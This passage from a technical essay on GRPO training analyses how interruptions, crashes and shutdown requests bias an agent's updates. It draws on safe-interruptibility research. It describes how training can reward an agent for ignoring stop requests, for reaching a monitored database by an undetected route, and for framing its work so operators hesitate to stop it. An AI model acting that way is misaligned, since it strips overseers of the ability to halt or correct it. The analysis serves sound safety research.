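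|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none stopped | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | no successes |

The group gives no gradient unless a shutdown makes its scores mixed. The penalty on each stopped attempt shrinks as the operator stops more of them, but it disappears only when no attempt succeeds. When seven attempts are stopped, the eighth gets the largest positive advantage possible in a group of eight, although it was no better than the others. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) raises the same concern about lucky guesses, which get a large weight when successes are rare.

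Suppose that interruptions stop 5% of all episodes on this bug. If they always stop whole groups, 5% of the groups are all zeros, the other 95% are all ones, and none of them gives a gradient. If they stop each episode independently, a group of eight has no interruptions with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. The remaining 34% of groups contain at least one false failure, and nearly all of those are mixed. The trainer loses the same number of episodes in both cases, but only independent interruptions push the policy away from what it was doing.

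On hard tasks, separate interruptions have a small effect in the opposite direction. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain a success. Stopping 5% of episodes at random lowers that to 32%, because a stopped episode would occasionally have been its group's only success. That group then scores all zeros, and the policy loses an example it could have learned from.

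Whether a crash affects a whole group depends partly on how the trainer assigns episodes to machines. If a machine that hosts all eight siblings fails, it produces one all-zero group. If the machine hosts one episode from each of eight groups, its failure puts a false zero in every group, and on tasks that the agent has mastered, each of those episodes gets an advantage of −2.65. Keeping siblings together avoids these penalties, but the agent then learns nothing from the successes and failures the group would have had without the crash.

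Faults can also spread between episodes. Pu and colleagues list a worker process that runs out of memory because of another episode on the same machine, and corrupted state carried from one episode to the next. When training iCoder-27B, Yang and colleagues found that compiler crashes, simulation timeouts and GPU failures could prevent a verdict, and that the policy had been learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own.

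A grader can also make the same error on several answers to a question. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's errors on the eight answers to the same question, and suggests that shared formatting and the question's difficulty may explain it. If the grader rejects a notation that all eight answers use, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one correct answer uses that notation and other answers pass, that answer gets a penalty.

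### When all the siblings receive a stop request

Siblings start from the same prompt, so all eight receive any stop request in it, such as a request to leave the faulty function alone. If all eight obey, the function stays broken, every attempt scores 0, and GRPO neither punishes nor reinforces obedience. If all eight ignore the request and fix the bug, their rewards are again equal, and GRPO doesn't reinforce disobedience either.

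*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in safety training. Eight proper refusals of a harmful request all get a reward of 1, so they give no reward-driven gradient. Eight unsafe responses with equal rewards would also give none. In the paper's experiments, GRPO showed no learning on 30 prompts but did learn on 1,000. The paper attributes this to groups with equal rewards but does not report how common they were.

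Obedient attempts avoid the penalty only if every attempt in the group obeys. If one ignores the request and completes the repair, its normalized advantage is +2.65, and each of the seven obedient attempts gets −0.38. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the update equals 0.33 times the difference between the score of the disobedient attempt and the mean score of the obedient ones. The clearest difference between the two kinds of attempt is probably that one ignored the request, so the update makes ignoring it more likely. A request that reaches only one session has the same effect as an individual shutdown, because an agent that obeys gets a negative advantage whenever any sibling succeeds.

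Suppose the policy obeys 99% of the time, obedient attempts always score 0, and disobedient ones always fix the bug. About 92% of groups of eight then contain only obedient attempts and give no gradient, while almost all of the other 8% are mixed and reinforce disobedience. No group reinforces obedience, because an obedient attempt never scores above the others in its group. At 99.9% obedience, only 0.8% of groups contain a disobedient success, so training still reinforces disobedience, but more weakly.

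In the small-model experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, half of the runs learned the target skill when the expected number of groups containing a success was about 35. If a policy obeys stop requests 99% of the time, it would take about 450 groups to get 35 that contain an episode that ignored the request and succeeded. The models in those experiments had at most 85 million parameters and were learning a single skill, so this is only a rough indication of how quickly a large language-model agent might learn to ignore stop requests.

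## When the negative advantage changes behavior and when it averages out

The advantages calculated so far are for single groups, but training adds up the updates from thousands of groups. In one group, the operator may shut down an attempt in which the agent read the code before editing, and the update makes reading first less likely. In another, the operator may shut down an attempt in which the agent edited at once, and the update makes reading first more likely. The policy drifts steadily in one direction only if the expected update, the average over all possible groups, points in that direction. A hidden interruption doesn't change the direction of the expected update, but an interruption that depends on the agent's behavior can reverse it.

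### The expected update under hidden interruptions

Suppose the trainer samples episodes of one task in groups of G. Let Rᵢ be the reward that episode i would get if nothing stopped it, and let J be its average. Let Zᵢ be 0 if an interruption stops the episode and 1 otherwise, so the trainer records rᵢ = Zᵢ · Rᵢ. Because the interruption is hidden, Zᵢ is 0 with the same probability q whatever the agent writes. Let sᵢ be the sum of the scores of the tokens the agent wrote before the episode ended.

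With mean-centered advantages, episode i contributes (rᵢ − mean(r)) · sᵢ to the update. The group's mean contains the episode's own reward with a weight of 1/G, so the average contribution has two parts:

E[(rᵢ − mean(r)) sᵢ] = ((G − 1)/G) · E[rᵢ sᵢ] − (1/G) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[rⱼ sᵢ]

The terms with the siblings' rewards average to zero. Siblings run separately, so E[rⱼ sᵢ] equals E[rⱼ] · E[sᵢ], and the average score E[sᵢ] is zero because each token's score averages to zero given the text before it. This is also why a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. An interruption removes the later tokens from the sum, but it can't depend on tokens the agent hasn't written yet, so each remaining token's score still averages to zero.

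The remaining term is E[rᵢ sᵢ]. If an interruption stops the episode, rᵢ is 0 and the product is 0 too, however much the agent had written. Otherwise the episode is complete and the product is Rᵢ sᵢ. This happens with probability 1 − q regardless of what the agent does, so E[rᵢ sᵢ] = (1 − q) · E[Rᵢ sᵢ] = (1 − q) · ∇J. The expected update is therefore

((G − 1)/G) · (1 − q) · ∇J

If interruptions stop 5% of episodes at random, the expected update is 95% as large as it would have been and points the same way. This is also true when an outage stops every episode in a group. Every recorded reward in that group is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update, and the same reasoning applies to the other groups.

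The proof sums the token scores, as a trainer does when it pools the tokens of the whole batch, up to a common scale. GRPO's original averaging instead divides each sᵢ by the length of the episode. The agent's choices affect that length, so the average of the quotient need not be zero, and the update acquires a length-related bias even without interruptions.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the algebra, because σ comes from the same rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the identity that Bay and Yearick proved, g = σ(s₊ − s₋), settles the question for a single task. Let p be the success rate without interruptions and P = (1 − q)p the recorded success rate. The average score is zero overall and E[r s] equals ∇P, so a recorded success has an average score of ∇P/P and a recorded zero has an average score of −∇P/(1 − P). Subtracting the two gives

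E[g] = E[σ] · ∇P / (P(1 − P))

Since ∇P = (1 − q)∇p, the expected GRPO update also keeps its direction, but its size changes by an amount that depends on the task. With groups of eight and 5% of episodes interrupted, the expected update falls to about 95% of its former size on a task the agent solves 5% of the time, and to about 89% on a task it solves 99% of the time. Hidden interruptions therefore slightly reduce the influence of mastered tasks on the average update, even though an interrupted episode gets its largest single penalty on those tasks.

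### A check with two actions

Suppose the only choice that matters is whether the agent reads the code first, which leads to a working fix 75% of the time, or edits at once, which works 50% of the time. One logit controls the choice, and the agent currently picks each option half the time. The score with respect to that logit is +0.5 when the agent reads first and −0.5 when it edits at once. The operator stops 20% of all attempts at random, so the recorded success rates are 60% and 40%, and the mean reward in a very large group is 0.5.

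| What happens | Share of episodes | Advantage | Score | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads first, stopped | 10% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.025 |
| Edits at once, stopped | 10% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.025 |
| Reads first, passes | 30% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.075 |
| Reads first, fails | 10% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.025 |
| Edits at once, passes | 20% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.050 |
| Edits at once, fails | 20% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.050 |

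The products add up to 0.050 in favor of reading first. Without interruptions, the gradient is the product of the two actions' probabilities and the difference in their success rates, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Eight tenths of that is 0.050, which matches the proof. The two rows for stopped attempts cancel exactly.

The penalties would cancel for any other mix of the two actions. If the agent read first 90% of the time, the operator would stop nine times as many attempts that read first as attempts that edited at once, but the score of reading first would be only +0.1, against −0.9 for editing at once. The many small penalties on the policy's usual behavior would offset the few large ones on its unusual behavior.

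### The noise that remains

Even when the updates cancel on average, noise remains in any one run. Suppose both approaches always fix the bug when nobody interferes, the agent picks each half the time, and the operator stops 5% of attempts at random. The expected update is zero, but about a third of groups of eight contain both stopped and completed attempts, and these push the logit one way or the other. The standard deviation of a single normalized update is about 0.10. Independent updates accumulate with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 groups their sum is typically about 3.2 times the learning rate. If the two approaches are equally good, that drift does little harm on this task, although it may affect the agent's behavior on others.

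The cancellation also requires the policy to keep sampling the affected actions. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a Python tool on mathematics problems. Under GRPO the model stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps, and after 600 steps it averaged 30.3% on three benchmarks. With their own method, which uses one episode per prompt and the mean reward of the whole batch as its baseline, the model kept calling the tool about three times per episode and averaged 37.0%. They did not trace why the model stopped calling the tool under GRPO, and interruptions may have played no part. But once a policy has stopped calling a tool, it produces no more episodes in which the tool helps, so later groups can't correct the mistake.

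### Interruptions that depend on what the agent does

One step of the proof, which takes the factor 1 − q out of the average, relies on interruptions being independent of the agent's behavior. If the probability of interruption varies from episode to episode, E[rᵢ sᵢ] is the gradient of the average recorded reward, which is no longer proportional to J. In the two-action example, the expected update depends on the difference between the two recorded success rates. Each action's recorded rate is its true success rate multiplied by its chance of not being interrupted.

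Crashes at random moments are the most common case. Suppose each step carries a 0.5% risk of a crash. A careful repair takes 64 steps and works 70% of the time if it finishes, while a quick patch takes 19 steps and works 60% of the time if it finishes. About 73% of careful repairs finish without a crash, against 91% of quick patches, so the recorded success rates are 51% and 55%. The expected update favors the quick patch, although the careful repair is better. For training to favor the careful repair, its true success rate would need to be at least 1.25 times that of the quick patch. The crash risk per step is the same for both approaches, and the agent may never see a message about a crash. But the crash is not a hidden interruption in the strict sense, because the agent's choice of approach changes its probability.

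The update is correct for the training environment, where long attempts fail more often. It is wrong only if the agent will later run somewhere more reliable. Learning to avoid a command that fills the disk is useful in either environment.

Response length can also change in ways that the expected reward does not predict. Hu and colleagues continued training a tool-using model from a single checkpoint in two ways. When they averaged the loss within each episode, the share of responses cut off at the token limit went from 18.8% to 17.2%. When they pooled tokens, it rose to 45.3% in about 150 updates and the mean response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, even though hitting the limit rarely helps earn reward. They attribute this to failed responses being longer, so that pooling gives penalties more total weight than rewards. Their baseline was the mean over different prompts, and they suggest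 that using a group's own mean may keep penalties and rewards balanced when the group's answers have similar lengths.

An interruption can also depend on where the agent goes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and brings it inside, for a reward of 0. Going out would earn 0.4 more than staying in if there were no shutdowns, but with them it earns 0.1 less on average. If each trip were one episode, GRPO would on average train the robot to stay inside.

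For a software agent, the equivalent might be a monitor that stops any session in which the agent accesses a production database. Stopped sessions score 0, so training favors leaving the database alone. It equally favors reaching the database by a route the monitor doesn't detect, since both raise the recorded reward.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct this, because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, whether the baseline comes from the siblings, the rest of the batch or PPO's value model. A value model that predicted lower reward outdoors because of shutdowns would reduce the penalty on whatever the robot was doing when the operator arrived. But the predicted reward would drop as soon as the robot went out of the door, so the decision to go out would get the penalty instead. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either, because for a single task it multiplies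 the gradient of the recorded success rate by a positive number. Correcting the direction requires a different reward for interrupted episodes or a different choice of which episodes to train on.

### A stop request that the agent ignores 1% of the time

The agent has the most influence over an interruption it can refuse. In the earlier example, all eight siblings see a stop request, which the agent ignores 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for obeying and 1 for carrying on. Suppose one logit controls the choice.

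A group is mixed with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or 7.7%. Nearly all mixed groups contain exactly one attempt that continued, with an advantage of +2.65 against −0.38 for each of the others. The score of continuing is 0.99 and the score of obeying is −0.01, so the group's update to the logit is

(2.65 × 0.99 + 7 × 0.38 × 0.01) / 8 = 0.33

which is the group's standard deviation, as the identity requires. To average over all groups, Bay and Yearick give the exact sum for a single logit, where p is the probability of the rewarded action:

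E[g] = (1/G) Σₖ C(G, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴳ⁻ᵏ √(k(G − k))

Here C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of G, and k runs from 1 to G − 1. With G = 8 and p = 0.01, groups with one episode that continued contribute 0.0247 and groups with two contribute 0.0011. The rest add less than 0.0001, for a total of 0.0258 per group in the direction of ignoring the request.

This push is small next to the 0.33 that a single mixed group contributes, but it has the same sign every time. If it stayed constant, it would add up to about 26 over 1,000 groups, compared with about 3.2 for the random pushes from hidden interruptions in the earlier example. It grows, though, because the more often the agent ignores the request, the more groups reward it for doing so. With a learning rate of 1 on this single logit, the frequency of ignoring the request would double from 1% in about 20 groups, and from 0.1%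 in about 190. Practical learning rates are far smaller, but the ratio between the two figures wouldn't change much, so a policy that obeys more reliably at the start keeps obeying for longer.

The expected update for one logit grows with the group size G and approaches √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.10 here. Groups of eight produce only about a quarter of that limit. Discarding uniform groups, comparing rewards with a fixed reference, or not dividing by the standard deviation also changes the size of the expected update, but not its sign.

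In a group of eight with one attempt that continued, the seven negative advantages for obeying account for only 1% of the update, and the +2.65 advantage for continuing accounts for the other 99%. This is because the score shrinks as an action becomes more certain. Its size is 0.01 for an action the policy takes 99% of the time and 0.5 for one it takes half the time. Even the largest possible penalty in a group of eight, −2.65, produces a gradient of only about 0.026 on the logit of the near-certain action.

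The effect on the probability is smaller still, since a given change in the logit moves a probability near 1 much less than one near a half. Together, these two effects mean that a penalty of a given size reduces the probability of an action at 50% about 1,260 times as much as that of an action at 99%. The same is true of any near-certain token in an interrupted episode, such as the later letters of a file name that the agent has begun to type. Most of the penalty's effect therefore falls on the few tokens where the policy was undecided, which are often where the agent made its decisions. Because of the softmax function's shape, direct penalties do little to weaken well-established obedience, but rewards for rare disobedience can still weaken it.

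### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's paper started a line of theory about learners that neither resist nor seek interruptions. They asked how to keep an operator's interventions from biasing what a reinforcement-learning agent learns when the task's reward function is correct. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent as safely interruptible if the expected value of the policy it learns is the same whether or not interruptions occur during training.

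Orseau and Armstrong's main idea was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior instead of an event in the environment. When the operator presses the button, an interruption policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions, such as stepping back from a cliff, and the task then continues. An interruption function determines from the history when this can happen, and a probability θ, which rises toward 1 over time, limits how often it does. The agent's ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruption function and interruption policy, it converges to the best behavior for a world without further interruptions.

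They give a small example of an agent that fails this test. In its starting state, the agent can take an action with reward 0.9 and stay there, or an action with reward 1 that leads to a second state, where it can be interrupted. An interruption forces it to take an action with reward 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Without interruptions, always taking the action with reward 1 has a value of 2, and staying put has a value of 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, interruptions reduce the first value to less than 1.75, so an agent that maximizes its reward with interruptions included never enters the second state. At every step, its value without interruptions is 0.2 lower than that of the policy the designers wanted, and more training doesn't shrink the gap.

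Whether interruptions bias a learning algorithm depends on how it estimates future reward. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward each action leads to, and updates each entry using the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. An interruption that forces a poor action doesn't lower the estimate, so Orseau and Armstrong were able to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so it learns to value states with frequent interruptions less. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

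*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) also lists policy gradients, the family that includes GRPO, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so. Like Sarsa, these methods learn from the behavior that actually occurred. The paper includes a test in which an agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the end of the episode, and a button off the direct path disables it. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that gets stuck ends with −100. If the direct path took ten steps, walking it would score −30 on average, and pressing the button would score higher as long as the detour added fewer than 70 steps.

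This is consistent with the proof for GRPO, where hidden interruptions left the direction of the gradient unchanged, because the two results make different assumptions. Safe interruptibility must hold for every possible pattern of interruptions, including those that depend on the agent's history, so a single counterexample refutes it. The warehouse, the small example and the corridor are all counterexamples, because in each the agent chooses whether to enter the place where interruptions occur. The proof for GRPO covers only patterns unrelated to behavior, for which the policy with the highest recorded reward also has the highest true reward. When interruptions depend on behavior, the expected GRPO update moves the policy toward avoiding them, as Leike and colleagues' verdict implies.

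The older positive results don't carry over easily to language-model agents. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states that the agent visits infinitely often, and a task that continues after the interruption. A software agent's history of file listings and test output rarely repeats, and a shutdown ends its episode. Switching to Q-learning would not be enough either, because if the trainer records a shutdown as an ordinary ending with reward 0, the interruption becomes part of the environment and Q-learning would learn to avoid it too. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning's protection applies when the interruption overrides the agent's actions, but in their corridor it holds the agent in its cell. They tested A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. In the set of environments that includes the corridor, both learned to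 collect the visible reward and did poorly on the hidden measure of intended behavior.

An agent can also influence the person who interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when the car behind is very close. The car behind therefore earns more by following too closely, and Adam stops using his brake even though it still works. Similarly, a language-model agent would collect more reward if it learned to describe its unfinished work in a way that made operators reluctant to stop it.

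### False penalties and the role of the group

Hidden interruptions are an extreme case of the problem with assigning credit to whole episodes. *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards such as test results, argues that researchers have misunderstood the group's purpose. According to the paper, the group helps estimate a baseline, but its underlying function is to prevent false penalties on the sound parts of failed attempts. *TTPO* (2026), which trains a model on answers graded by majority vote, attributes this protection to partial cancellation between successes and failures that contain the same correct tokens. *TTPO* applies GRPO only to the failures, which removes this cancellation, so it penalizes only the half of the tokens that it scores as most responsible for the error.

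Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, compared the probability of every token before and after individual GRPO steps. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the episode's advantage, and the share of tokens that became more likely was similar in successful and failed episodes. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on the successes, so it comes from the interaction between the two kinds of episode. A token's update depends on other tokens in the batch, mainly copies of the same token that the model also wrote with low confidence. Their approximate formula for the strength of this link contains the factor (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two copies. The factor is 0.0001 for two copies at 99% and 0.25 for two at 50%.

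They tested the formula by removing tokens from the loss and checking how other tokens' probabilities changed. Removing random tokens made no consistent difference. When they removed uncertain copies of a token, those copies turned out to have been raising the token's probability in about 75% of cases. The tests used mathematics problems, where attempts at the same question share much of their wording. An agent's attempts diverge more, so an interrupted episode probably contains more tokens with no counterpart in a successful attempt from the same group.

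Wu and colleagues reason that if the group mainly prevents false penalties, another safeguard could replace it. They propose negative token filtering, which Hu and colleagues describe as masking the high-probability tokens in failed episodes. This allows training with one episode per prompt. Wu and colleagues report results comparable to group-based methods on reasoning tasks and better ones on agent tasks. According to figures that Hu and colleagues reproduce from Wu's paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 90.5% of familiar ALFWorld settings and 86.3% of new ones, compared with 78.6% and 76.8% for GRPO with groups of eight. On five mathematics benchmarks, a smaller model scored 35.3%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO.

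One qualification to their diagnosis is that the average score is zero with or without siblings, so false penalties cancel in expectation under a batch mean as well as a group mean. A group can make them cancel within a single update, which matters when batches are small or noisy. To test how much the group's own mean contributes, Hu and colleagues gave two versions of their method the same 128 episodes per update, divided into either 128 prompts with one attempt each or 32 prompts with four. Both versions used the same loss and filtered no tokens. Over 30 paired evaluations on competition mathematics, the version without siblings was ahead by 0.43 points, less than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next. On ALFWorld, it reached 98.3% and 96.5%, above the filtered method, though in a different training set-up. These results suggest that neither siblings nor a filter is necessary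 to control false penalties if the loss gives each episode equal weight.

Removing the penalties altogether can make a model worse. When Hu and colleagues dropped the negative advantages of all failed episodes, the tool-using model stopped calling the tool, and its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 36.2% when the negative advantages were kept. Penalizing every token of a failure equally can also do harm. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports that under GRPO the likelihood of correct responses can rise only marginally or even fall, and attributes this to such uniform penalties.

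A filter that removes the penalty from high-probability tokens would protect the routine parts of an interrupted episode, where the penalty was already weak, but the agent's uncertain decisions would still be penalized. It would do almost nothing to stop training from teaching the agent to ignore a stop request. If the agent almost always obeys, the filter removes the penalty on obeying, but that penalty supplied only 1% of the push toward ignoring the request. The other 99% comes from the reward for the one attempt that continued, which a filter on failed episodes doesn't change.

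## Discarding uniform groups or giving them a signal

Filtering tokens in failed episodes does not address uniform groups. Some developers discard these groups and sample more until the batch is full. Others change the advantage so that a uniform group produces a gradient. Both remedies are meant for tasks that are too hard or too easy for the policy. But an all-zero group can also come from a power cut, or from eight agents that obeyed a request to stop, and the trainer handles it the same way.

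### Dynamic sampling

Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the discarding method in *DAPO* (March 2025) and called it dynamic sampling. They had noticed that the share of prompts their model solved on every attempt kept growing during training, so fewer groups in each batch affected the update, which became smaller and noisier. Their trainer draws a batch of prompts, samples G outputs for each with the current policy, and scores them. It drops every prompt whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect and puts the remaining groups in a buffer. If the buffer is not full, the trainer repeats these steps with another batch of prompts and the same policy. When the buffer is full, the trainer computes normalized advantages as GRPO does and updates the model.

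The test of dynamic sampling used a 32-billion-parameter model, with groups of 16 and batches of 512 prompts. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. The eight-point gain therefore measures what dynamic sampling adds to those four changes. Later models have scored far higher on this benchmark.

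Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling adds little time, because a synchronized system waits for its slowest outputs anyway. Others have found the overhead to be large. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess image quality, reports that dynamic sampling removed all uniform groups (15.75% of the total under GRPO) and slightly improved the results. But dynamic sampling also required 1.87 times as many outputs and about 40% more time per epoch, and the final system went back to GRPO. The training software for *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a model for school mathematics, generated three to nine times as many samples as it needed for a batch. Many of the discarded samples were in mixed groups that didn't fit in the batch, so the developers began saving those for the next one.

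*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, gives the average number of attempts needed for one mixed group:

attempts per mixed group = G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With groups of eight, it takes about 14 attempts on average to get one group with mixed outcomes when the success rate is 10% or 90%. It takes about 104 in the earlier example, where the agent ignores a stop request 1% of the time.

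### Replacing the prompt or redrawing it

DAPO replaces a discarded prompt with a different one, and some newer systems do the same. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, draws twelve times as many prompts as it needs, keeps mixed groups until the batch is full, and masks any slots that stay empty. *LightningRL* (2026) discards a prompt that fails its test and draws a new one. *State2State* (2026), which trains language-model agents, samples further groups until it has enough mixed ones or reaches a limit. If a prompt yields no correct output, *GDEPO* (2026) instead samples the same prompt again until a correct output appears or the attempts run out.

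Replacing uniform groups with mixed ones makes the expected update 1/M times as large, where M is the share of all sampled groups that are mixed, because uniform groups no longer dilute the average. In ALFWorld, 61% of groups are mixed, so the factor is 1.64. This factor is the same for every task, so it acts like a higher learning rate, and an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient, largely cancels it. The lasting benefit is that each update is less noisy because it averages over more mixed groups.

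Dynamic sampling discards most groups from very hard and very easy tasks, so those tasks become rarer in the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this biases training toward tasks of medium difficulty. But GRPO with a fixed group size already has this bias, because the discarded groups have no reward gradient there either. The filter therefore doesn't change how much one task counts relative to another.

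Redrawing the same prompt does change the relative weights, because it divides each task's expected update by that task's own chance of producing a mixed group. In the stop-request example, this chance is 7.7% and the expected GRPO update is 0.0258 per group in the direction of ignoring the request. Each group that survives redrawing contributes on average

0.0258 / 0.0773 = 0.33

which is 13 times as much. The push per sampled attempt is the same as before, since the trainer needs 13 times as many attempts. The push per update is what changes.

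Redrawing uniform groups until a mixed one appears removes a protection that reliable obedience had under GRPO. If the agent ignores the request 0.1% of the time, the expected GRPO update falls to 0.0026, about a tenth of what it is at 1%. With redrawing, the update stays at 0.33, but the trainer needs about 1,000 attempts to get each mixed group. Limiting redraws restores some of the protection. If the trainer gives up after ten groups, it finds a mixed one 55% of the time when the agent ignores 1% of requests, and 8% of the time when it ignores 0.1%.

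The two variants also produce very different batches. Suppose one training task in ten contains such a request, the agent ignores the request 1% of the time, and it solves each of the other tasks half the time. With replacement, fewer than 1% of the groups come from tasks with the request, and the push from these tasks is 11% larger than under GRPO. With redrawing, a tenth of the groups come from these tasks, and each of those groups contains at least one attempt that ignored the request and earned a reward.

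Giving hard tasks extra attempts or extra weight should have a similar effect. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes larger sampling budgets for prompts with low pass rates. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with low or zero observed success, and reports that this helps particularly when training from scratch. If the reward comes only from the tests, a task where the agent usually stops when asked is indistinguishable from a hard task.

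### What the filter keeps

Both variants remove groups in which every attempt obeyed the request and keep groups in which an attempt earned a higher reward by ignoring it. Removing the uniform groups loses only the gradient of the divergence penalty, if the trainer uses one. That penalty would have pulled the policy toward a reference model that may obey more reliably. Developers who inspect only the filtered batch will also overestimate how often the agent ignores the request. In the 1% example, about 13% of the attempts in the remaining groups ignored it, so developers have to measure how often the agent obeys before filtering.

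Discarding uniform groups makes an outage that stops all eight attempts slightly less harmful. The trainer samples another group, so the outage wastes computing time but no longer dilutes the update. A shutdown of a single attempt becomes more prominent, because on a task that the agent otherwise always solves, the trainer keeps the group only due to the shutdown.

Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 50% of the time, and 5% of attempts end in a hidden interruption. The filter keeps 34% of the groups from the mastered tasks and 99% of the others. A quarter of the final batch is then groups that the trainer would have discarded if no attempt had been interrupted. Their updates still average to zero on choices that don't affect success, but they take up space in the batch and add noise. In the earlier case of two equally good ways to fix a bug, the standard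 deviation of the update was about 0.10 per sampled group. It is about 0.18 per group that the filter keeps.

### Filtering in agent training

The gains seen in mathematics have carried over only partly to agents. When Wang and colleagues added dynamic sampling to GRPO for their 4-billion-parameter model, success fell from 62.4% to 49.6% in ALFWorld and from 57.7% to 46.2% in WebShop, and barely changed in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (83.9% to 82.4%). The same filter raised scores on mathematics problems with tool use, from 50.0% to 54.7% on one AIME benchmark and from 30.8% to 39.0% on another.

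They then combined the filter with GiGPO, which also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. This raised success from 56.6% to 76.8% in WebShop and from 82.7% to 86.2% in Sokoban. They conclude that filtering helps GiGPO, although ALFWorld success fell from 81.1% to 60.6%. The method is also sensitive to its settings, as raising the maximum number of sampling tries from two to three improved ALFWorld success by 22 points.

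They attribute the poor results with GRPO to rewards that are not purely 0 or 1. The reward included a fixed penalty for badly formatted output, and early in training many groups failed completely because of format errors. Within such a group, a correctly formatted failure could still score above a badly formatted one, so the model could learn the format. A filter based only on task success discards these groups. The same would happen with any other secondary reward. If a trainer gave separate credit for obeying a stop request, the filter would still discard every group in which all the attempts failed the tests, even if some had obeyed and others had tried to carry on.

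### A fixed reference

The alternative to discarding a uniform group is to compare its rewards with something outside the group. The simplest version, which Nie and colleagues call the Sign advantage, is

A = 2r − 1

A successful attempt gets +1 and an attempt with zero reward gets −1, regardless of the other attempts in its group. This is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. If all eight attempts in a group obeyed or all eight were interrupted, each gets −1 instead of 0. If all eight succeeded, each gets +1.

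In the GSM8K runs described earlier, Nie and colleagues' model reached only 28.4% with the normalized group comparison and groups of four. With the fixed reference it reached 73.8%, again averaged over seven runs. The fixed-reference runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%, but the worst was far above the best run with the normalized comparison. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller. The model averaged 85.8% over five runs with the fixed reference and 81.7% over seven runs without it, though every run with the fixed reference still beat every run without it.

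They attribute the difference to the uniform groups. A third method, which gave each attempt in an all-zero group of four an advantage of −1/4, scored 45.9%, between the other two, even though its expected gradient was smaller than that of the normalized group comparison. They did not compare the fixed reference with dynamic sampling, so their results show that uniform groups greatly hindered training, but not which remedy works better. The fixed reference also seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The chance that a single answer was right rose by 11.9 points, while the chance that at least one of 100 answers was right rose by only 2.2.

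That kind of improvement is a concern for stop requests, because the policy can already ignore a request but rarely does. Nie and colleagues prove that the expected gradient from all-zero groups raises the probability that at least one of the G attempts succeeds. When success requires ignoring the request, groups in which the policy obeyed every time push it toward disobedience.

The size of the push follows from the earlier rule that the average score is zero. The constant −1 drops out, and the expected update is twice the gradient of the success rate. For a single logit this is

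E[g] = 2p(1 − p)

or 0.0198 when the agent ignores the request 1% of the time. The expected push is thus somewhat smaller than GRPO's 0.0258, but it comes from different places. Under GRPO, nearly all of it came from the reward for the rare attempt that carried on. With the fixed reference, half comes from that reward and half from the penalties on obedient attempts. Groups in which all eight obeyed supply 47% of the total, where they used to supply nothing. Each one pushes the logit by only 0.01, but they make up 92% of all groups.

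The fixed reference also makes the updates less noisy relative to their mean. In this example, the standard deviation of a single group's update is 3.5 times the mean under GRPO and 1.7 times the mean with the fixed reference, so the trend toward ignoring the request is detectable after fewer groups.

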